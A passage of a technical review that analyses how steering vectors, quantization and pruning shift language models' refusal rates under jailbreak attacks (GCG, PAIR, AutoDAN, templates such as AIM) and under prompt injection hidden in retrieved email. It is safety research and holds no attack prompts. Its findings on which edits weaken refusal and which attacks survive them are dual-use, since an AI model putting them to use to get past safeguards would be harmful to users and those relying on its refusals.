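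As evidence, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured, token by token, how much steering changed the predictions of Llama 3 and Gemma. The change was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then levelled off. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because any two models would probably agree more halfway through an answer, where the preceding words strongly constrain the next one, than at the start.

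Prefix injection and GCG also try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. If the first-token account is right, steering affects the same decision as those attacks, as the shared-threshold explanation requires. Steering should then add little to an attack that already produces that opening. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this prediction directly.

A second line of evidence, a two-dimensional picture of the activations in Llama 3, is weaker because two vectors that look almost the same in it had very different effects on behaviour. In the picture, compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance steering cut the model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut it only to 83%. Xiong and colleagues themselves call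 the picture a qualitative illustration.

Those refusal rates also depend heavily on the judge. With a fine-tuned Mistral model as the judge, compliance steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, a fall of 56 points. With a smaller classifier as the judge, the rate fell 14 points, from 25% to 11%.

### Steering against over-refusal

Models that refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods for reducing this over-refusal in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the steered models on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 jailbreak prompts, made by putting 100 harmful requests into each of 25 jailbreak templates collected from the internet.

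In the main experiments, the data used to build each vector included harmful requests that the model should still refuse. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength to balance compliance with harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones. Steering increased compliance with harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, and most changes in compliance with plain harmful requests were statistically insignificant. But under the templates, all five methods made all four models less safe. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety fell by 19 to 30 points from a baseline of 55%.

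Here are the results for the simplest method, in which the vector is a difference between average activations. The rates are harm scores from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies replies as harmful or safe.

| Model | Plain, before → after | Change in log-odds | Templates, before → after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% → 7% | +0.9 | 45% → 73% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 13% | +1.0 | 8% → 23% | +1.2 |
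| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% → 14% | +0.2 | 40% → 56% | +0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% → 4% | −0.7 | 40% → 56% | +0.6 |

A single shift in log-odds fits the results for the two Llama models well. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised harm by 4 points on plain requests and by 28 under the templates, an interaction of 24 points, but the shifts in log-odds were nearly the same. Both increases could therefore come from the same movement of the threshold, and a developer who checked only plain requests would have missed the larger one.

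Gemma's results are harder to explain with a single threshold. If steering had shifted plain requests as much as it shifted the templates, the harm score on plain requests would have risen from 8% to about 14%, but it fell to 4%. Shrinkage toward the threshold can't explain the fall either, because it would have raised both rates, which started below 50%. All five methods produced the same fall on plain requests and a rise of 10 to 16 points under the templates, but they were tested on the same model and the same requests, so the five results are not independent.

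A possible reason is that the vectors were trained to preserve refusals of plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among the training examples, so the steering may preserve refusals only for the kind of request in those examples. That would require the model to represent plain and templated requests differently enough for one vector to push them in opposite directions. But Goyal and Daumé got similar results from vectors trained without the harmful examples, which makes this explanation less convincing.

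They looked for the cause in Qwen 7B's activations and found that templates moved harmful requests close to the region that harmless requests occupy. Steering that makes the model answer harmless requests would then make it answer the disguised harmful ones too. This is compatible with a shared threshold, because a disguised request would need only a little steering to cross it.

One of the five methods removes the part of the steering vector that overlaps with the direction for refusing harmful requests. It still lowered safety by 9 to 25 points under the templates. This result and Li and colleagues' partial success in removing the refusal component both suggest that steering can weaken resistance to templates without acting along the usual refusal direction.

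### Random directions

Steering with a random vector can weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B with 1,000 random directions each and sent them the plain requests from JailbreakBench. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The average was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen.

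The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so these figures don't come from a damaged model producing nonsense. At the strength used for Llama, steering lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. The effect varied greatly by subject. Llama's compliance reached 13% for requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content, which is consistent with some refusals having much wider margins than others.

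Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into components with recognisable meanings. Average compliance was again 4.6%, and 817 of the 1,000 features tested made the model comply with at least one harmful request. Some of the most effective features represented harmless concepts such as brand identity.

The features that weakened refusal had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who could predict a vector's effect from that overlap. The two findings are compatible if trait vectors with a large overlap act partly along the refusal direction, while vectors with almost none interfere with the model's computation in some other way. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap, 75% to 85% of the effect remained, which also suggests that vectors can disturb refusal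 in more than one way.

These experiments show that an edit with no intended connection to safety can make a model less safe, but they don't test whether it helps some kinds of attack more than others. Korznikov and colleagues tested the random vectors only on plain requests. Because compliance without steering was zero, a random vector that strengthened refusal would have looked the same as one that did nothing. Under a shared threshold, random vectors could either strengthen or weaken refusal, so a proper test would need attacks that already succeed some of the time.

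### Gradient-optimized attacks on steered models

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tests GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and template attacks on three steered models. The researchers looked for a single component of a steering vector that weakens safety but adds little to the desired trait, and removed it. They fitted this component using only three template attacks. Removing it also lowered ASR under GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and they report that the benefit transferred fully to these attacks.

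This is good evidence that steering helps template and GCG attacks at least partly through the same mechanism. If the two attacks had relied on entirely different parts of the model's safety behaviour, a correction fitted to templates should have done little against GCG. However, a full carry-over doesn't imply that steering raised both success rates by the same amount.

More detailed results are available for a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent retrieves, such as an email, so that the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends against this by finding a direction linked to following such instructions and subtracting it from the activations of all retrieved text. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this reduced the attack success rate in a standard agent test from 47.5%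 to 7.9%.

Russinovich optimized GCG suffixes on the undefended model, where they succeeded in 5 of 8 cases, but none of the 8 succeeded on the steered model. When Russinovich optimized new suffixes with gradients taken through the steered model, only 2 of 52 succeeded. This suggests that the original suffixes' fit to the undefended model explains little of the drop in success, although the first test was very small.

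The new suffixes were not strong attacks. They succeeded in 22 of 52 cases when replayed on the undefended model, while the same injections without any suffix succeeded in 26. Two suffixes succeeded against the steered model, and one of them worked only on that model, as expected of text fitted to a particular version of a model.

Russinovich also tried GCG on injections that keep the agent's intended action but change a detail, such as an address. One of 52 succeeded on the steered model, and it worked just as well without the suffix GCG added, so the gradient search did not contribute. Russinovich does not call this robustness, because the first search optimized for an immediate action, while the model's actual failures came after some reasoning, and a second search that accounted for the reasoning mostly failed to converge.

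Attacks that varied the wording did better. A search over 24 phrasings of the altered-detail injection succeeded on 13 of 18 test cases with steering and on all 18 without it. The most effective phrasings included bland corrections, whereas Russinovich had fitted the steering direction using instructions that claimed authority. In another test, a language model rewrote injections against the live agent over six rounds. Steering cut its success rate from 67.3% to 17.5%, and most of the remaining successes came from the starting texts rather than the rewrites.

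The contrast between GCG and the wording searches looks like a difference between kinds of attack, but results on injection are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless, such as sending an email, and the model fails by obeying the wrong source. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, and has to overcome the model's refusal to provide the content. CounterSteer also does not edit the user's own message, so it would leave a jailbreak typed there unchanged.

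Random vectors also seem to affect injections and harmful requests differently. In Russinovich's controls, random vectors of the same size as the defensive one never made injections more successful, but the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues used made models comply with harmful requests they had always refused.

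## Quantization experiments

Few studies compare how quantization affects refusal across several kinds of attack. Belkhiter and colleagues ran an early one on Vicuna 13B.

### Vicuna under seven attacks

The experiment used 56 "How to" questions written for the experiment, covering seven topics, including bombs, hacking and theft, at eight levels of harm each. The model was asked each question in seven ways: plainly, after a misleading introduction, inside a role play, and through PAP (in which a language model rewrites the request as a persuasive argument), PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG.

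They then tested two compressed copies, made with AWQ and GPTQ. Both methods round the weights of a finished model, using sample text to choose the rounding that does the least damage. Belkhiter and colleagues class AWQ as quantization-aware training, in which the model keeps learning while its weights are rounded, but AWQ involves no further learning. The distinction matters when comparing studies. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) review earlier work in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* and conclude that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety, while the evidence on methods applied after training is inconclusive.

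The table gives the success rates according to human readers.

| Attack | Original | AWQ, re-run | AWQ, transferred | GPTQ, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33.9% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Misleading introduction | 30.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Role play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| PAP | 80.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
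| GCG | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

With only 56 questions, chance could account for some of these changes. If the results for the two models were independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ would be

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/56 + p₂(1 − p₂)/56]

and a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors either side. For the AWQ copy, compliance with plain questions rose by about 11 points, with an interval from −7 to +29, so there may have been no rise at all. The success of re-run GCG fell by about 27 points, with an interval from −41 to −13. The interaction is about −37 points, with an interval from −60 to −15. Both models answered the same questions, so the samples are not really independent. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, but it needs the result for each question.

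The interaction remains after conversion to log-odds. Plain questions shifted by +0.5 and GCG by −1.9, a difference of −2.4 with an interval from about −3.7 to −1.0. An equal shift in every refusal margin can't produce this difference. Shrinking every margin to 27% of its size would fit both plain questions and GCG, but it fits the other attacks less well. With that shrinkage, PAIR would have fallen to about 68% and role play to about 56%, while the misleading introduction would have risen to about 44%. PAIR fell only to 86%, role play stayed the same and the misleading introduction hardly changed. GCG therefore fell more than the results for the other attacks would suggest. It is also the only one of the seven attacks that needs gradients, and rounding can make gradients less useful to a search.

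For the three attacks that search for a prompt, replaying old prompts gives different results from searching again. When Belkhiter and colleagues replayed PAIR's prompts on the AWQ copy, 16 of its 53 successes failed, and a new search recovered 11 of them. AutoDAN lost 16 of 56 and recovered 12. For both attacks, most of the apparent resistance disappeared once the attacker searched again, as the fitted-attack explanation predicts. GCG recovered fewer than half of its 28 lost successes. Some prompts might also fail when replayed on an unchanged model, because a search keeps a prompt after a single success. Replaying them on the original Vicuna would have shown how many.

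The size of the interaction depends on the judge as well. Belkhiter and colleagues also had a GPT model sort the replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. According to this judge, the rate of full compliance after quantization rose from 30.4% to 32.1% on plain questions, a difference of one question, and fell from 41.1% to 26.8% under re-run GCG. This gives an interaction of −16 points, with an interval (−40 to +8) that includes zero.

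For transferred GCG, the success rate according to human readers fell from 92.9% to 42.9%, while the full compliance rate according to the GPT judge rose from 41.1% to 62.5%. The 62.5% may be a mistake, because full compliance is a stricter standard than success and is lower than the human success rate in the other 27 results that allow the comparison.

Another weakness is that many of the questions are harmless, such as how to pull a shot of espresso, get a flu shot or kill a Python script. A model that answers them has not failed, so part of any change in the success rate may be unrelated to safety.

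### Forced and free openings

Even with better questions, testing one compressed copy could not show whether Vicuna had changed because of quantization in general, AWQ's particular rounding, or simply a disturbance of that size. In November 2026, Kaya tried to separate these possibilities using three smaller models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B). Kaya decided on the main tests before collecting the data for them and compared every copy with its original on the same prompts.

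The study has two main settings. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 plain harmful requests and continues a compliant reply whose first eight tokens come from a copy of the same model without its refusal direction. In the free start, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts based on tactics that real users have tried, and it writes the whole reply itself. Neither setting uses a search-based or gradient-optimized attack, though the forced start directly supplies the kind of opening that GCG is designed to elicit.

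The 8-bit copies served as a baseline for meaningless change. Kaya got identical replies when running the same weights twice, but in the forced start the 8-bit copies matched the original word for word on only 7% to 35% of prompts. Many labels changed as a result, but the overall rates barely changed.

At 4 bits, some compliance rates did change. The table shows the changes in percentage points and includes a third test, in which the plain requests had no forced opening.

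| Model | Plain request | Plain request, forced start | Jailbreak prompt, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +2.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.0 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The two large changes, +6.2 for Qwen2.5 and −10.3 for Llama, are statistically clear and go in opposite directions, but the size of the first is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which copy of the model had written each one, and estimated from them that the forced-start shift in Qwen2.5 was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Most replies hit the 128-token limit, and the automatic judge often marked a reply as harmless if it was cut off just as it began to comply, whereas Kaya counted such replies as harmful. But Kaya was the only labeller, and the interval is wide.

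Llama's compliance with plain requests fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, and its compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The fall was about 8 percentage points larger for jailbreaks, which looks like an interaction, but in log-odds both falls are about 0.4, as expected if a single refusal threshold applies to both. The close match may be partly luck, because the fall on plain requests is not significant after correction.

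The forced-opening results are harder to explain with a shift of −0.4. The original Llama complied with 30.6% of the plain requests when Kaya forced the opening, so that shift should have lowered compliance by about 8 points, but compliance didn't fall. Kaya then put a generic agreeable opening on the replies to the 400 jailbreak prompts, and Llama's drop in compliance after quantization shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3. The two conditions used the same model, quantization and prompts, and the drops differ by about 9 points, with a rough interval of 3 to 15 if the conditions are treated as independent. Kaya cautions that the forced opening raises compliance even before quantization, so the comparison isn't exactly like for like.

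This agrees with the first-token account from the steering experiments. If quantization mainly changes how Llama opens a reply, it will have little effect when someone else has written the opening. An attack that reliably produces an agreeable opening might work as well on the quantized copy as on the original, even though the quantized copy is better at resisting weaker jailbreaks.

Qwen2.5 behaves differently. Its compliance with plain requests rose whether Kaya forced an opening of eight tokens, two or none. The rise with no forced opening was the smallest in percentage points, but only because the original model complied with just 1.6% of the requests. In log-odds it was the largest, at about +1.0 compared with +0.4 for eight tokens. On the jailbreak prompts, compliance did not rise significantly with or without a forced opening. Quantization therefore seems to have weakened Qwen2.5's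 resistance to plain requests but not to jailbreaks, although the two sets of prompts also differ in how harmful the requests are.

A better-matched test does not support such a difference. On SORRY-Bench, Kaya compared quantization's effect on requests in their basic wording with its effect on rewritten versions of the same requests. For the 4-bit copies, the difference between the two effects was +2.9 points for Qwen2.5, +1.0 for Llama and −1.5 for Qwen3, and all the intervals included zero. Llama's interval ran from −5.6 to +7.9, so a difference of several points is still possible. SORRY-Bench's rewrites also disguise requests less than a full jailbreak template does.

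### Errors of the same size

To find out what decides the direction of these changes, Kaya built copies with artificial rounding errors. If W is a matrix of weights and Q(W) its rounded version, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W

Kaya made a mirror copy, W − E, in which each weight moves as far as in the quantized copy but in the opposite direction. In three more copies, Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, and in another three, replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. All of these copies ran at full precision, so they differed only in the pattern of changes to the weights. As a check, Kaya added the actual quantization error to the original weights, which reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points.

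The next table shows the two cases in which quantization had a clear effect. Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
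| Gaussian errors, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The six random copies shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, and both intervals include zero. The mirror copies shifted in the opposite direction from the real ones. The shift was almost proportional to the error, at 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5 and −7.2 for Llama. Its direction seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding, because disturbances of the same size in the mirror and random copies did not have the same effect.

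The result is less clear for Llama, whose three shuffled copies all became less compliant, by 4.8 points on average, almost half the real shift. So some of the effect may come from the sizes of the errors within each group of weights rather than their exact arrangement. A single random copy can also shift a lot. Compliance rose by 6.5 points in one Gaussian copy, but six random copies are too few to estimate how often such large shifts happen.

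These results undercut any general rule that quantization makes models safer or less safe. The sign of the effect differed between models, and between methods on the same model at about the same number of bits. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M produced neither. Methods with the same nominal number of bits can change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The errors of Kaya's default method had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those of GPTQ and about 0.1 with those of MXFP4, another 4-bit format.

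General damage to the model is no better at predicting changes in jailbreak compliance. Kaya measured this damage as the drop in the probability each copy gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. By this measure, MXFP4 did the most damage to Qwen2.5 but barely changed its forced-start compliance. The Llama copy with half the real error lost only 0.005 on a log scale, yet its jailbreak compliance fell by 5.8 percentage points. This measure could still have missed a lost ability, since Kaya did not test practical skills.

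Kaya tried the artificial errors in only one setting per model. If jailbreaks and plain requests share a threshold, a random error that makes Llama comply with more jailbreaks should also make it comply with more plain requests, allowing for the different starting rates. Testing this would require running each copy with random errors against several kinds of attack.

### Eleven attacks on small models

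Wang, He and colleagues (2026; earlier version 2025) compared a broader range of attacks in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*. They tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters with 70 harmful questions, asked directly and through eleven attacks. Five of the attacks use gradients to build a suffix. The others include handwritten templates, PAIR, PAP, AutoDAN and Crescendo.

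The experiments also included copies of the Qwen2.5 models quantized with AWQ and with GPTQ at 4 and 8 bits. Quantization slightly reduced the success of the attacks, particularly the gradient-optimized ones. AWQ gave the largest reduction, 15.9%. Belkhiter and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model, where GCG's success rate fell the most under AWQ, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

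The attacks' starting success rates don't explain this pattern well. On the original Qwen2.5 3B, GCG succeeded on 54% of the questions and PAIR on 63%. A shift toward refusal shared by all attacks should have lowered both rates by about the same number of points. It should have lowered the rates of the other four gradient attacks by less, since they started between 15% and 34%.

Lost ability does not explain the results well either. If quantization had made the Qwen2.5 models less capable, attacks in ordinary prose should have lost the most effectiveness, because a model has to follow the story in a role play or the argument in a persuasive prompt, whereas it needs little understanding to react to a garbled suffix.

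Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization compresses activations and so filters out the noisy features that jailbreaks exploit. This is doubtful for AWQ and GPTQ, which round the weights and not the activations. A simpler possibility is that the gradient search works less well on a rounded model, which would make the compressed models harder to attack with that tool but no more inclined to refuse. Testing suffixes found on the compressed models against the originals would help distinguish the two explanations, because suffixes from a poor search should also be weak against the originals.

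Lost ability matters elsewhere in the study. Two MobiLlama models complied with 53% and 64% of plain harmful questions, but Crescendo succeeded only 1% and 9% of the time. Their replies to complex attacks often had little to do with the request, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rates to poor understanding. Across the unedited models, higher MMLU scores were associated with fewer successes for plain questions (rank correlation −0.71) and more for Crescendo (+0.54). Compression severe enough to damage a small model's understanding could therefore raise its compliance with plain requests and lower it under complex attacks, even if the model has no separate defences against each.

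### Why audits of refusal disagree

Most other audits of quantized models don't compare many kinds of attack, and they disagree even about plain requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models. Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, while the quality of their ordinary answers stayed about the same. *Q-resafe* (2025) and Al Hakim and colleagues also found that quantization made models less safe. By contrast, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit AWQ left attack success unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, the weakest of the nine before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

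The choice of model explains part of this, since Kaya found opposite shifts in two models of the same size. But results can conflict even for one model and one method. In Kadadekar's audit of Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal rate on plain requests fell by 22.7 points in the AWQ copy and 20.9 in the GPTQ copy. In Kaya's study of the same model, compliance with jailbreaks hardly changed in the AWQ copy and fell by 5.2 points in the GPTQ copy. The two studies used different requests and judges, and they probably rounded the weights differently too, because AWQ and GPTQ rounding depends on the software and sample text used. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

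Kadadekar and Kaya do agree on Q4_K_M, which never changed refusal by more than 3 points in any of Kadadekar's six models, according to a language-model judge. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested other methods on Llama and Mistral models and found that none was consistently best at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits appears safer in several studies. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tested models with small random changes to the prompt, rounding to 8 bits preserved safety, while rounding the weights to 4 bits tended to reduce it.

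*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares two 4-bit copies of Qwen3 4B with the original on 300 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The original fulfilled 14.7% of the requests, a copy made with simple rounding fulfilled 19.0%, and a copy made with AWQ fulfilled 11.0%. With 300 requests, neither copy is clearly different from the original, but the two copies differ from each other by about 8 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 14. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen3 4B was also more compliant than the original on SORRY-Bench, by 3.8 points, but an audit that used AWQ could have reached the opposite conclusion.

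Simple 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3 4B's compliance with deceptive requests from 42.7% to 53.7%, a larger increase in percentage points than for the more plainly harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization affects subtler violations more. But the deceptive requests started closer to 50%, where the same shift in log-odds changes the percentage more. In log-odds, the two increases are similar, at about 0.4 for the deceptive requests and 0.3 for SORRY-Bench.

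Some apparent losses of safety come from incoherent replies. When Agnihotri and colleagues rounded the smaller Qwen3 1.7B to 4 bits, its rate of fulfilling harmful requests seemed to rise from 56.7% to 77.6%, but its share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. One reply to a request for an insult repeated itself about "insinuations" without insulting anyone. The model's success rate on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%, so it had also lost much of its general ability. A judge that counts every reply except a refusal as compliance would count incoherent replies as harmful behaviour. Kaya's judge labelled them separately.

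Checks for refusal phrases are especially prone to such errors. On one compressed copy of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar found that a phrase check and a language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Agnihotri and colleagues showed that a suffix can be fitted to succeed more often on a compressed copy than on its original, but it widened the gap between the two by only 5 points when a language-model judge measured success, compared with 27 points for a phrase check. Two language-model judges can agree much more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 and Kadadekar's main judge gave the same label to 89.9% of replies, and using Claude as the judge did not change which copies had a serious loss of refusal while quality stayed stable.

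Audits also differ in how the model picks its words. Kaya always took the most probable next token, which makes replies repeatable, whereas deployed models usually sample. When Kaya let the original models sample, two runs of Llama disagreed in their labels on 18.9% of forced-start prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on only slightly more, 19.4%. Prasad and Pal found that higher sampling temperatures, which make less probable tokens more common, made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable even when average attack success changed little. One test in *Q-resafe* generates 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings. An audit that counts a request as a failure if any of many replies is harmful can report a much higher failure rate than one that checks a single reply. It can also find a different effect of quantization on the same two models.

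## Experiments that remove weights, layers or cached tokens

Pruning weights, skipping layers or discarding cached tokens can damage a model more than rounding its weights does, so lost ability is a more serious possibility. One of these edits also produced a larger difference between kinds of attack than any quantization experiment did.

### Light pruning and jailbreak templates

The simplest way to prune a model is to delete its smallest weights, but a small weight can still matter if the number it multiplies is usually large. Wanda, a popular pruning method, allows for this by giving each weight w the score

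S = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size (the norm) of the input that w multiplies, measured on a sample of text. For each output of a layer, Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that feed into it. The model needs no further training.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% and 30% of the weights in three chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They assembled 225 harmful tasks and gave each one to the models on its own and inside ten jailbreak templates. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna refused more often as pruning increased to 20%. At 30%, Llama 2 Chat was less safe than its unpruned version, and Vicuna kept only part of its gain. Mistral, which refused least before pruning, changed little and inconsistently. Hasan and colleagues infer that light pruning strengthens the effect of a model's existing safety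 training, though three models are too few to establish this.

The effect also varied between templates. The table shows the share of tasks that Llama 2 did not refuse when they were presented without a template and with two of the ten templates.

| Prompt | Unpruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task | 14.2% | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| AIM template | 38.2% | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37.8% |
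| CHARACTER template | 41.8% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 45.8% |

Pruning 20% of the weights cut the success rate of the AIM template by about 22 percentage points and that of the CHARACTER template by only 5. The difference of 16 points has an interval of roughly 4 to 28, and starting rates can't explain it because they were similar for the two templates. Two attacks of the same kind can therefore respond quite differently to the same edit, so a study that compares GCG with a single template could mistake a peculiarity of that template for a difference between kinds of attack. The final version of the paper adds a GCG test, but it uses only ten requests, so one changed reply moves the success rate by ten points.

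Hasan and colleagues explain the added resistance through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the one the model is processing. They ranked the tokens of each prompt by the attention they received. In the pruned models, the words of the harmful task ranked higher relative to the template around them, which might make the task easier to recognise as harmful. Llama 2 gained less resistance when they pruned only its feed-forward layers and left its attention layers intact, which fits this explanation. But the shift in attention kept growing with the amount of pruning, while resistance peaked at 20% and then fell, so attention to the harmful words can't be the only thing that determines whether the model refuses.

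Lost ability doesn't explain the gain in resistance either. At 20% pruning, Llama 2's MMLU score fell only from 48.3% to 47.3%, and it was just as good at finding answers in a long document. The judge also counted wrong or inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model that tried to comply and failed would still have counted as jailbroken. In one example, the pruned model replied in the persona specified in the template and then refused the task, so it had evidently understood the template.

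*Compressed but Compromised?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, also found that light compression raised resistance to jailbreaks and heavier compression lowered it. Resistance rose when 10% to 30% of the weights were pruned, and when the model was quantized down to 4 bits. The pruning result supports the earlier finding on light pruning. The 4-bit result is harder to generalise, because other studies found that quantization can raise or lower resistance depending on the model and the rounding method.

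### Heavier pruning and adversarial suffixes

Pruning 50% of a model's weights mostly makes it less safe. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that this much pruning significantly reduced a model's trustworthiness, while 4-bit quantization preserved it. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) examined whether changes in the refusal direction explain the loss of safety, using requests with and without an adversarial suffix.

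They deleted half the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wanda measures the inputs on sample text, and they ran it once with harmless instructions and once with harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused. They also pruned Llama 2 by deleting its smallest weights. For the attack, they computed several suffixes in advance and kept the three that worked best. The last column of the table shows the cosine similarity between the pruned and original models' refusal directions.

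| Model and pruning | Plain request | With suffix | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unpruned | 16% | 9% | 1 |
| Llama 2, Wanda with refused requests | 17% | 13% | 0.35 |
| Llama 2, Wanda with harmless text | 17% | 24% | 0.54 |
| Llama 2, smallest weights | 60% | 35% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3, unpruned | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refused requests | 1% | 4% | 0.73 |
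| Llama 3, Wanda with harmless text | 4% | 13% | 0.90 |

On unpruned Llama 2, the suffix seems to make the attack weaker, probably because the plain requests lacked the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends, while the requests with a suffix had them. Comparing the two rates for one model is therefore unsafe, but comparing the unpruned and pruned models within each column is still informative.

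Pruning Llama 2 using Wanda with harmless text raised the attack success rate by 15 points with a suffix and by 1 point without one. If each rate rests on 100 requests, the 14-point difference between these increases has an interval from about 0 to 28 points. In the quantization experiments, by contrast, GCG lost more effectiveness than other attacks. Under the fitted-attack explanation, an edit this large should break suffixes computed in advance, presumably on the unpruned model, but they became more effective.

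Deleting the smallest weights raised the success rate by similar amounts in log-odds, about 2.1 for plain requests and 1.7 for requests with a suffix. Some of those successes may be nonsense, because Chhabra and Khalili counted every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, and this pruning method damaged the model's general abilities the most.

In the copies quantized with AWQ and an 8-bit method, the refusal direction had a similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning harms safety more than quantization does because pruning changes this direction. Their pruning results don't show such a simple link, since in both models Wanda calibrated on refused requests changed the direction more than Wanda calibrated on harmless text but harmed safety less.

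The similarity scores may also overstate the change. In four of the five pruned models, the chosen direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model. Vectors from different layers or positions could differ even in an unchanged model. In the one pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90.

The original direction still had some influence in the pruned models. Chhabra and Khalili strengthened it by changing the weight matrices W that write to the activations in one layer:

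W' = W + α·r·rᵀ·W

Here r is the original refusal direction and α is a small constant, so the layer writes slightly more along r. In the Llama 2 copy made with harmless text, the attack success rate fell from 24% to about 14% with a suffix and from 17% to about 14% without one. Some of the lost resistance to suffixes therefore seems to involve the same direction as ordinary refusals.

Damage to a model's abilities does not reliably make it safer or less safe. *UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, compared compression methods. After pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept 40% of its reasoning score and all of its safety score, while Qwen2.5 7B kept 79% of its reasoning score and 77% of its safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04. The safety score combines resistance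 to jailbreaks with refusal of plain harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones, so it could hide differences between attacks.

### Compressing the key-value cache

The most direct claim that an edit affects kinds of attack in opposite ways comes from work on the key-value cache. As a model reads a conversation, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token. The key k determines how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and the value v holds the information they take from it. When the model processes a new token, it computes

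output = Σ aⱼ·vⱼ

where the attention weight aⱼ depends on how well the new token matches the key of token j. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and can take up a great deal of memory, so operators compress it.

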